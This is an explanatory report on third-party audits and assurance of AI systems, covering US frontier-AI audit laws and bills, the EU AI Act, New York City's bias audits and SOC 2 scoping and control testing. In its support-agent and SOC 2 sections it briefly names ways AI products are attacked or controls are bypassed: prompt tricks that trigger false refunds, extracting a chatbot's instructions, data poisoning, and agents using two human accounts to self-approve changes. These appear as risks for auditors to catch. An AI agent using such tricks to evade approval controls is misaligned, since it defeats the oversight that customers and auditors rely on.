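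In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to ML Strategies, a consultancy, the draft would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and obtain third-party audits. It would also override some state rules for three years, though accounts differ on how much it would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would leave in place the measures it describes in New York, California and Illinois.

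A more detailed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) by Obernolte, followed in July. It has two kinds of examination. All developers it covers face a yearly audit very like the Illinois one, and the biggest also face a continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The table compares both with the Illinois audit. All three apply only to developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold.

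| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; starts in 2028 | Bill | Bill |
| Who is covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI, over three years |
| What the assessor examines | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
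| Who may examine | A competent third party with no financial interest | The same | A licensed verification organisation |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| What officials receive | Redacted report | Redacted report, plus the full text for the Department of Commerce | Full report for the Department of Commerce |

The verification organisation could object to the 70% in the earlier example, which neither yearly auditor has to do. It would also prescribe corrections. If it delivered its report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to reply with its planned corrections. The organisation would then have a week to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Department of Commerce, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

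A report could also expire early. If new information or a change to a model invalidated a finding, the organisation would have to submit a supplement within seven days. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop developing, deploying or internally using the model. A first order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for breaching the ordinary audit and verification duties. A qualified opinion in a SOC 2 report has no comparable consequences.

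The organisation would find the bill's standard hard to apply consistently. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of that risk's probability and size. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model's benefits are worth $5 billion and that a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The first puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and the model passes. The second puts it at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and the model fails. They would have no generally accepted way to decide which estimate is right, so these criteria could easily fail the accountants' test of reliability.

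The bill deals with this partly through licensing. The department could license an organisation only if it submitted an adequate plan showing its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The department would have to revoke the licence if technical change made the methods obsolete, or if models the organisation had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards. The second rule wouldn't apply if the organisation had spotted the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but the licensing rules don't guarantee that two verifiers would agree.

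The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in this area, explicitly including third-party audits. It would presumably block the Illinois audit before or soon after it began. States could still set rules for the AI systems they buy, so a state government could require assurance reports from its own suppliers.

As of December 2026, neither text is law. The July text still has a blank for the bill number, and any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Under the Illinois law, a developer could comply by meeting federal rules that the state agency recognises, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A voluntary pledge such as the Accord would probably not qualify.

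### California and the other states

California lawmakers have considered ways to organise AI assessors. Under SB 813, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, the state would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. Early versions would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. It wouldn't by itself require any company to be audited, so its effect would depend on other laws that do.

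Shortly before the Illinois governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers were following their published frameworks. Legislators elsewhere have mostly copied the requirement to publish a framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus on publication. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the common template as the foundation for a de facto national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Developers would prefer to publish the same document in California, New York and Illinois, but the three states still differ on audits.

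### When the EU lets companies assess themselves

The EU's AI Act is much broader than the American measures. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which include ordinary business software when used for a sensitive purpose. Before selling one, the provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider can do this alone in some cases but in others needs a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national government has designated for the purpose.

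Which route applies depends on the system:

- For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. No outside body has to look at a CV-screening tool before it goes on sale.
- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied official European standards or common specifications. If these don't exist, or the provider follows only part of them, it needs an outside assessment.
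- For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the provider follows the procedure for that product. A medical device that needs a notified body anyway has the AI requirements examined in the same process.

The EU AI Act sensibly requires an outside assessor for biometric systems when the provider has no agreed standard to measure itself against. Without a standard, the provider would be both interpreting the law and assessing its own compliance. The Act still allows providers of recruitment tools to do both.

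A notified body that examines a biometric system reviews the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years (five for AI in regulated products) and audits the provider periodically. Without a certificate, the provider can't lawfully put the system on the market. Under either route, the provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which doesn't include changes it planned and documented at the start. A buyer sees a CE mark and a declaration of conformity, and can look up most listed systems in a public database, but doesn't receive a description of the tests as it would in a Type 2 report. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies).

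The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. One reason for the delay was that the European standards weren't ready. The delay also postpones evidence on whether self-assessment works for recruitment tools.

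The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies may choose to sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

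Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must take account of the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception allows for how few evaluators there are, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators reduces outside checking just when more models need it.

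The evaluation results go into a report for the EU's AI Office. This differs from an assurance report because the evaluator tests the model and doesn't give readers an opinion on the provider's claims. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

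### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but has produced very few. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies in the city have needed an independent "bias audit" from the past year for any automated tool they use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The criteria are precise enough that two competent auditors with the same data should get the same result. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer could comply with a ratio of 0.2 as long as it published the result. American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio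 below 0.8 as a warning sign in employment cases, and a low published ratio could help a rejected candidate who sues. An employer with bad results may therefore prefer to publish nothing and pay a small fine. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 student investigators. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, which is fewer than one document for every ten employers.

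The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define this narrowly. For example, an employer isn't covered if its recruiters treat a tool's score as one factor among several and give it no more weight than the others. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its recruiters, and an outsider can't see how they use the score. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing report could mean that an employer was ignoring the law, had decided the law didn't apply, or used no such tool.

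In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office found that the city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in roughly two years. Some complaints may never have reached the department, since three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline didn't get to the right place. Complaints are also a poor way to catch missing notices, because a rejected candidate who was never notified often doesn't know that software was involved.

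The department had also examined 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's reviewers looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some might have had an innocent explanation, but a difference that large suggests that the department didn't look very hard or didn't know what to look for.

The Illinois law avoids some of these problems. Whether it covers a company depends on revenue and computing power, which are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relied on a score. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, so officials will have a list of companies that should submit reports. A handful of very large developers is also easier to watch than thousands of employers. None of this improves the quality of the audits, and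 New York's low numbers are little evidence about quality either.

### Arguments for and against a mandate

Apart from small customers' lack of leverage, the case for a mandate depends on whether the people who could be harmed are customers. A shop that buys a chatbot may pay for evidence that its own data is safe, but it has little reason to pay for evidence that the underlying model won't help a stranger attack a power station. The people near the power station have no contract that would let them ask for a report. This is a good argument for government involvement in catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for requiring every chatbot company to buy a SOC 2 report, since business customers can often ask for that themselves.

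Akerman argues that if a law only requires developers to publish safety frameworks, outside readers can't tell whether the developers follow them. An audit gives readers that information, even if the auditor doesn't assess whether the framework is any good. An outside auditor also has less reason than the developer's staff to overlook a failure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors could bring a wider range of expertise.

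The same organisation also explains why a mandate might disappoint. It is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know and to foresee how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. If a government mandates a test now, companies may spend years preparing for a poor one. Illinois partly avoids this by having auditors check compliance with a framework, which they already know how to do, but this leaves the most important judgements to the developer. The FRONTIER Act doesn't leave those judgements to the developer, so it faces the difficulty of building reliable evaluations.

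A fixed deadline with too few competent assessors would mean rushed audits or high prices, and perhaps audits by firms with little experience of AI. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory only a year after the department had licensed an organisation with capacity for the work, and GAO would report every year on whether the market was competitive and independent. The Illinois duty starts in 2028 whether or not the market is ready, which at least gives firms a date to prepare for.

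Opponents also worry about cost and the effect on innovation. According to CSIS, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because of concern about overregulation. The cost argument is strongest for small companies, which the frontier measures exempt. The cost of one audit a year is unlikely to stop a developer with revenue above $500 million from building a model. Several slightly different audits would be more of a nuisance, and Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. A single federal audit would fix that, but a federal law that blocked state audits without requiring its own would leave developers unaudited.

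### Who pays when an assessor misses something

A mandate works only if assessors are willing to sign the reports, and a mistake about a frontier model could ruin them. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million from an engagement and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it misses a fault and faces $10 billion in claims. Its expected loss is $10 million, twice its fee, so a sensible firm would refuse the work or charge far more. In practice the firm would go bankrupt long before paying $10 billion, but that prospect would also deter it. EY had the same worry about vouching for AI products.

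The FRONTIER Act would create a liability shield that protects licensed verification organisations from being sued over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the organisation's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless would be immune from these claims, however severe the harm. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anybody, the owners couldn't sue the verifier, even for wilful misconduct.

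This seems to me more protection than the problem requires.

A cap on damages would also limit the verifier's risk, but would still give it a financial reason to be careful. Under the bill, the main deterrent would be losing the licence. That could be serious for a firm that does nothing else, but less so for a large accounting firm with other business.

A legal shield for developers, like the one in early versions of SB 813, gives companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, which could suit legislators who don't want a mandate. But developers are then paying partly for protection in court, which a lenient certifier can provide as well as a strict one unless the state supervises certifiers closely. The shield could also leave an injured person worse off when the certifier's examination missed the fault.

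The FRONTIER Act contains no matching immunity for developers, so a victim who couldn't sue the verifier could still try to sue the developer. If a legislature gave both immunity, the victim might have no one to sue, and neither company would face much liability for a careless assessment.

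## Deciding what the report covers

An assessor examines only what the engagement covers, and in a SOC 2 examination the provider's management chooses the scope. The scope can be a whole company, a division, a single function or one type of information, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria*. An AI provider with five products can therefore have only one of them examined and truthfully tell every customer that it has a SOC 2 report.

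ISAE 3402 limits management's freedom to choose the scope. Assessors must refuse a scope so narrow that the report would be useless, and the company must not omit or distort information relevant to the system it describes. But the rule against omissions covers only that system. If a provider describes only its business chatbot, leaving out its phone app doesn't make the description inaccurate.

### How a true report can leave a risk out

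Suppose an AI provider sells a chatbot and has a clean Type 2 report. The table lists seven choices the provider could have made about scope and, for each, something a customer might wrongly assume the report covers.

| Choice | Inside the scope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | The provider itself | A company it bought in March, which sells a similar chatbot under the same brand |
| Service | The business chatbot | The free version that some of the customer's staff use |
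| Model version | The two models in general release | A preview model that customers can switch on |
| Interface | The website | The phone app, which keeps copies of conversations on the phone |
| Region | Servers in the United States and Ireland | Servers in Singapore, which Asian customers use |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June | A break-in on 14 July |
| Promises | Keeping outsiders away from conversations | Keeping conversations out of training data |

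A customer can catch some of these gaps by comparing the report with the contract, since the names of the company, the product and the server region should match. Model versions are harder to check because the contract may promise only "the chatbot", while the provider adds and retires models every few months.

The least obvious choice is which promises the provider's controls are judged against. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the assessor in a SOC 2 examination judges controls by whether they achieve the provider's "service commitments and system requirements", meaning what the provider has promised its customers and what the system must do to keep those promises. A 40-day-old conversation on the provider's servers is a failure if the provider promised to delete conversations after 30 days, but it may be fine if the provider promised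 to keep them "only as long as necessary". AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) sensibly includes commitments to customers among the sources of a company's risk, but this also means that a provider can get a clean report more easily by promising less.

The provider also chooses which of the five SOC 2 categories the report covers. Only security is required, according to KLR's *Understanding the Trust Services Criteria Critical for Successful SOC 2 Compliance*. A provider can therefore leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes information completely and accurately. That category comes closest to covering whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

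Two providers that make all these choices the same way can still receive clean reports that list different controls. Agency Cybersecurity, a compliance vendor, gives the example of a supplier to banks and a startup with one cloud account, which meet the same criteria in different ways.

### Reading the system description

Management's system description sets out what the assessor examined. The assessor's opinion covers this description, so a customer can rely on it more than on a sales page. According to the contents listed by the bookseller World of Books, the AICPA's guide for assessors deals separately with the provider's commitments, its individual controls, security incidents, the customers' own responsibilities and subservice organisations. The description also covers the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data and, in a Type 2 report, any significant changes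 during the period.

A provider could fill in these headings vaguely, writing that its platform "uses leading AI models to help support teams". That wouldn't show a customer what could go wrong. To do so, the provider could name the model and its developer, say where it keeps the instructions that steer the model, and state that the model can issue refunds of up to $100.

The current description criteria date from 2018. When the AICPA revised its guidance on them in 2022, it asked for enough detail about the main commitments to give readers a reasonable understanding of the scope, the technology and the controls. EY adds that referring readers to a description published elsewhere is often not enough. This matters for AI providers because many document their models on web pages, which they can edit after the assessor signs the report. The customer would then have no way of knowing which version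 the assessor read.

The revised guidance also covers outside frameworks. If a provider promises customers that it follows one, such as the cybersecurity framework from the American standards agency NIST, that promise may belong in the description. The same presumably applies to a promise to follow an AI risk framework, so a customer who cares about one should ask the provider for that promise in writing.

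AI can also matter in a report on a company that doesn't sell AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* mentions companies that use AI to operate controls, develop software or monitor their systems. For example, a payroll company might use a model to select which unusual logins a person should review. The model is then part of a control, and a customer would want to know that somebody checks for the logins it misses.

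Assessors have had little official guidance on this. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) found no authoritative AICPA guidance to cite. Schellman's examiners would treat an AI system much like any other, because it too has logins, access rights and servers. They would also need to understand its design, configuration and handling of data. This is a reasonable start, but it favours the parts of an AI system that resemble ordinary software.

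A provider can at least identify the AI it has. EY's *13th annual SOC reporting conference highlights* places taking an inventory and defining the system's boundaries before the risk assessment in its steps for governing AI. This order makes sense because a provider can't assess the risks of a model it hasn't listed.

### The AICPA's two drafts

The AICPA is revising both sets of SOC 2 criteria, one for controls and one for the system description. The draft on controls came first. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that this draft adds points of focus on AI, including model monitoring and prompt manipulation. If the AICPA approves them, the new control criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although providers may adopt them early.

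The draft on the system description followed in November 2026. In *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, O'Bannon (2026) summarises it as an update to the criteria for describing a company's information system, without mentioning AI. The AI topics that Umesh lists belong to the other draft.

A point of focus on model monitoring may prompt an assessor to ask whether the provider monitors its model for problems, but it doesn't oblige the provider to tell readers which model it uses. The most useful description criterion for a buyer of AI services would require the provider to state which models and versions it uses, who can change them, what they can do without human approval and which companies receive the conversations. A provider can already disclose all this voluntarily, and a large customer can ask for it.

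### Who is responsible for what

An AI service usually depends on several companies. A chip maker supplies the processors, a cloud host runs them, a model developer trains the model, and an application vendor turns it into a product. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out servers, trains models and sells applications.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written a set of controls that divides up the work. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists the five roles in version 1.1, released in June 2026:

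- a cloud service provider runs the infrastructure;
- a model provider develops, trains and distributes the model;
- an orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a company's data and tools;
- an application provider sells the finished product;
- an AI customer uses it.

Version 1.1 also has 13 model security controls, which cover the model's integrity, the protection of its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its security in use.

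Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* describes shared responsibility for the matrix's controls among the four kinds of provider, and customers have guidelines of their own. For example, one control covers checking a model's output and blocking anything harmful. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), an auditor checks that the customer has its own rules for this, suited to its use, and that the customer regularly tries to defeat them. A customer therefore can't meet the control just by pointing to the developer's filters.

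The same guidelines call for an independent assessment of the customer's own use of AI at least once a year. The auditor should confirm that the customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits, and ask how the customer keeps up when a provider updates or retrains a model. A bank could arrange this, but a shop that bought a chatbot to save staff time probably won't, so some of the work that the matrix gives to customers won't get done.

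Other frameworks divide the chain differently. The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI (2026), gives data suppliers their own role and separates providing a model from serving it (running it for users). That second distinction matters for models with downloadable weights. If a developer publishes the weights and another company runs the model, the developer never sees the customers' conversations, so a report on the developer's security won't help protect those conversations. Two suppliers that use different frameworks could also each assume that a task belongs to the other.

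### One support agent and three reports

Suppose an online furniture shop buys a customer-support agent from a software vendor. The agent answers questions in a chat window and can refund up to $100. The vendor built it on another company's model, and every question goes to that company's servers. The vendor wrote the model's instructions and keeps the shop's policies and past conversations in a document store. The document store and the rest of the vendor's software run on a cloud host's machines.

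In the Cloud Security Alliance's terms, the host is a cloud service provider, the developer is a model provider, and the shop is an AI customer. The vendor is an application provider, and probably also an orchestrated service provider because it connects the model to the shop's documents.

The shop collects three Type 2 reports, all with unqualified opinions:

- The vendor's report covers security and confidentiality for the support agent from October 2025 to September 2026. It carves out the developer and the host.
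- The developer's report covers only security, for the service through which vendors use its model, from July 2025 to June 2026.
- The host's report covers security and availability for the data centre that the vendor uses, from October 2025 to September 2026.

The shop has a clean report on every company in the chain, which looks thorough. The table matches ten risks to the reports. A risk is "covered" if an assessor examined controls against it, but it could still happen.

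| Risk | Covered by |
|---|---|
| An intruder steals a disk from the data centre | Host's report |
| Another of the host's customers breaks into the vendor's part of a shared machine | Host's report |
| A former employee of the vendor reads the shop's conversations | Vendor's report |
| An engineer at the vendor changes the agent's instructions without approval | Vendor's report |
| The vendor leaves the document store open to the internet by mistake | Vendor's report |
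| A former employee of the developer reads conversations sent to the model | Developer's report |
| The developer keeps conversations for a year after promising to delete them within 30 days | None |
| A customer tricks the agent into refunding a purchase that never happened | None |
| The agent tells customers they have 60 days to return a sofa, when the shop allows 30 | None |
| A manager who has left the shop can still log in to the agent's control panel | None |

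The document store shows how reports are meant to fit together. The host leaves customers to decide who can open their files, and warns of this in its report. The vendor is one of those customers, so its assessor tests the access settings. Coverage of the agent's instructions is less certain than the table suggests, because the vendor's report includes them only if the vendor counts them as part of its software. If the vendor's approval process applies only to program code, an engineer could change the agent's behaviour by editing a text file without breaking any rule that the assessor tested.

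Neither report covers the developer's promise to delete data. The vendor's report covers confidentiality but excludes the developer, and the developer's own report doesn't cover confidentiality. A buyer who checked only that both companies had a SOC 2 report would miss this gap.

The developer can argue that the false refund happened because the vendor chose to let the agent pay out money, while the vendor can argue that the model should have resisted the trick. Neither has promised the shop anything, so neither assessor had a commitment to test against. The wrong advice about sofas falls under processing integrity, which the vendor left out of its report. Even if the vendor had included it, someone would have had to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable. The former manager's login is the shop's own responsibility, and no report on a supplier will show whether the shop removed it.

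The dates leave another gap. The vendor's and the host's reports run until September, but the developer's ends in June, so none of the three would cover a break-in at the developer in August.

### What the inclusive method would fix

If the vendor used the inclusive method instead, its assessor would also examine the relevant controls at the developer and the host. Because the vendor's report covers confidentiality, the assessor would check whether the developer deletes conversations on time. An August break-in at the developer would also fall within the report's period. But none of the reports would cover the false refund, the wrong advice or the former manager's login, because those gaps don't come from leaving out a supplier.

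The inclusive method also requires the developer to open its records to the vendor's assessor and sign its own assertion. If 500 vendors use its model and each asks for this, the developer faces 500 examinations a year, many of them about the same servers. It will refuse nearly all of them. The inclusive method is more practical when the supplier belongs to the same corporate group as the vendor or depends on the vendor for much of its income.

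The developer and the vendor could each close some of the gaps more cheaply. The developer could add confidentiality to its own report, which would take one larger examination and help all 500 vendors. The vendor could promise that its software checks every refund against the shop's orders and blocks any that don't match, whatever the model writes. An assessor can test that promise with a sample of refunds, without judging how easily people can trick the model. This kind of check doesn't work as well for the advice about returns, because there the model's answer is the product.

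### Organisation, system, model or use

The support agent could appear in an examination of the developer as an organisation, the model, the vendor's whole system, or the shop's use of that system. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which the developer sells three models, 500 vendors each build one product on them, and each product has 200 customers.

| Scope | Examinations needed | Suits questions about | Leaves out |
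|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 1 | Management, staff and general security | How any one product works |
| Model | 3 | Dangerous abilities and the protection of weights | Vendors' instructions, documents and tools |
| System | 500 | The security of a product and the limits on what it can do | Whether it suits a particular customer |
| Use | 100,000 | Results for particular people, such as job applicants | Everything the customer does with other products |

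An examination of an organisation is the easiest kind to share, and it can cover suppliers' controls, as the AICPA's cybersecurity examination does. It suits an investor or a board better than it suits the furniture shop, which wants to know about one product.

Governments worried about catastrophes have good reason to examine models, since a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous in any product. The same examination is of limited use to the shop, because the model might behave well in the developer's tests but badly with the vendor's instructions.

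Most customers would benefit most from an examination of the system, because it covers what they are buying. SOC 2 reports on software companies often have this scope. The AICPA itself is moving towards AI products. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA has joined the startup AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems and agents.

Examining each use gives the most relevant answer and costs the most in total. New York City's bias audits work roughly like this, because a hiring tool can produce different results with different groups of applicants. Nobody is going to pay for 100,000 independent examinations of support agents, but the shop doesn't need one. An independent assessor is useful when one company has to convince another, and the shop only has to convince itself. It could ask the agent 50 questions about its returns policy and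 compare the answers with the policy.

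## Testing controls in a SOC 2 examination

Once a provider has settled the scope, the assessor tests whether the controls within it work. The Trust Services Criteria used in SOC 2 date from 2017. The AICPA revised their points of focus in 2022, and Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) notes that this version still applied in August 2026. The AICPA has since proposed new criteria that deal with AI. Until those take effect, assessors mostly have to fit AI controls to criteria written for ordinary software, and some controls fit better than others.

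Suppose an AI provider sells a customer-support chatbot that runs on a model it trained. An assessor is examining it for a Type 2 report covering January to June. This table lists three of its controls. The codes are the AICPA's numbers for the criteria.

| | Risk | Control | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes | An engineer releases an untested version that gives wrong answers | A new version must pass a set test, and someone other than its author must approve it before release | CC8.1 (changes) |
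| Access | Someone steals the model's weights or edits the instructions that steer it | Only staff who need these files can open them, and a manager reviews the list of accounts every quarter | CC6.1 to CC6.3 (access) |
| Performance | Answers get worse as shops change their products and policies | Software scores the model on 500 test questions every week, and staff investigate any score below 92% | CC7.2 (monitoring), or processing integrity |

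The assessor can test each control by inquiry (asking staff), observation, inspection of records and settings, and re-performance (carrying it out again independently).

### Approval before a model change goes live

The assessor asks how new versions reach customers, then requests a list of every change that went live in the six months. The list should come from the system that installs new versions. If the provider drew it up from its approval records instead, a change that nobody approved wouldn't be on it, and every sampled change would pass.

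Suppose the assessor selects 25 changes from a list of 140. For each one, the assessor inspects the test results, the names of the author and the approver, and the times of approval and release. If software blocks unapproved changes, the assessor can also watch an engineer try to release one, then check whether anyone switched the block off during the period.

An exception might be a change that went live one evening but wasn't approved until the next morning, or a change that one engineer both wrote and approved. Since 2022 the points of focus have stressed that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

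AI agents make it harder to check that each change was approved by someone other than its author. *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, identifies blind spots in access and change management when agents borrow human IDs. For example, an agent using Ana's account could write a change and another using Ben's could approve it. The log would show two people, although no person had looked at the change. The assessor can ask which accounts agents use, but the provider may not have kept track.

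What the provider counts as a change also matters. The accounting firm Baker Tilly recommends formal change management for retraining and changes to a model's architecture, as well as for ordinary updates. A provider that rents its model may have no record of some changes, because the developer makes them. In that case CC9.2, the criterion on managing suppliers, may be more useful than CC8.1. The assessor can check whether the provider monitors the developer's announcements and retests its chatbot after each update.

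### Access to weights and instructions

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The model's instructions are easier to overlook because they may be only a text file, but one edit to that file can change every conversation.

The assessor requests the staff list, the two quarterly reviews and a list of the accounts that can open or edit each file. Watching an administrator export the account list gives some confidence that nobody edited it first. The assessor then repeats the manager's review by comparing the accounts with people's current jobs, and might ask an employee without access to try opening the weights.

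Suppose 14 accounts can open the model weights. One belongs to an engineer who moved to the sales team in February, so the provider failed to remove the access and then missed the error in its next quarterly review. Another belongs to a piece of software with no known owner. The assessor would want to check the logs to see whether either account had opened the weights, since that affects how serious the exceptions are.

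This test covers only the places where the provider says it keeps the weights. If a researcher copied them to a test server in May, the access list for the main store could still show no problems. An access list also doesn't show what authorised people do. Linford & Co, an audit firm, asks what controls prevent an authorised person from changing a model. To answer that, the assessor has to go back to the approval records.

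### Monitoring for worse answers

A chatbot can become less accurate even if nobody changes the model, which engineers call drift. If the shops add products or change their returns policies, a chatbot that answered 95% of questions correctly in January might answer only 88% correctly by June.

The assessor requests the 26 weekly scores, the test questions, the model's stored answers, the alert settings and the investigation notes. To re-perform the control for one week, the assessor marks the stored answers again and compares the result with the provider's score. The assessor also checks whether the provider investigated every score below 92% and whether anyone changed the 500 questions, since swapping hard questions for easy ones would hide a decline.

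The auditor would record an exception if the software didn't run for three weeks in March, or if nobody investigated a score of 90% because someone had lowered the alert level to 88%. A score of 90% that staff investigated the same day isn't an exception, because the control worked as intended even though the chatbot got worse.

This control probably doesn't belong in a report that covers only security. CC7.2 requires a company to watch for signs of attacks, natural disasters and errors, and to work out whether they are security events. A chatbot slowly getting worse at explaining returns isn't a security event. The control fits better under processing integrity, a category the provider can leave out of the report.

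### What the 2017 criteria reach and miss

The 2017 criteria can cover AI because they mostly set outcomes and let the company choose its controls. CC8.1, for example, applies to changes in infrastructure, data, software and procedures, and a model is presumably at least one of these. Baker Tilly lists other AI controls that fit the existing criteria, such as training models only on approved data, logging who uses that data and planning how to respond if someone tampers with a model.

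The criteria work less well for problems that don't involve a break-in or an unauthorised change. A customer who gets the chatbot to reveal its instructions is an authorised user, so the access lists and change records could still be flawless. Someone who posts false information on a public website, hoping that the provider will train a model on it, never accesses the provider's systems. The security criteria also don't cover whether customers know that a machine wrote the answer.

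The SOC 2 criteria do not specifically mention manipulated prompts or poisoned training data. A careful assessor could still raise these problems, because the criteria require a company to identify risks to its objectives. But if two competent assessors examined the same provider, only one might ask about them, so the criteria are less reliable here than they should be.

### Whether assurance can extend to output

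Accounting firms generally offer assurance on the controls around AI and avoid vouching for what a model produces, as PwC's AI report and EY's caution illustrate. The distinction is convenient because an assessor can use the weekly scores to conclude that the provider checked its chatbot every week, without concluding that any particular answer was right.

This position is harder to maintain under the processing-integrity criteria, which require a company to have procedures for delivering output completely, accurately, on time and to its specifications. Linford & Co suggests considering this category when a company supplies both the tools and the code for building and maintaining models. Baker Tilly says processing integrity means having models that "consistently deliver reliable outputs", but elsewhere it says more cautiously that an examination may consider *controls* over outputs.

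The distinction hardly matters for payroll. Each figure on a payslip has a correct value, so an assessor can recalculate 25 payslips. If eight are wrong, nobody will believe that the controls over the calculations worked.

A chatbot can be in the same position if its provider specifies what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the provider promises that at least 95% of answers about returns will match the shop's policy, and its staff check 1,000 answers a month. In May they mark 960 as correct. The assessor re-marks 50 of those 960 and finds six wrong. If that sample is typical, only about 845 of the 1,000 answers were right, far below the 950 promised. The assessor has examined the output, and the result counts against the control.

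Poor output would matter even if staff had graded every answer accurately, because the assessor judges the controls against the provider's commitments. If staff recorded 80% accuracy month after month and nothing improved, the assessor could hardly say that the controls worked.

The firms are therefore only partly right. An assessor doesn't have to promise that the chatbot's next answer will be correct, but persistently wrong answers are evidence that the controls failed. An assessor who refuses to look at answers can't properly test the controls over their accuracy.

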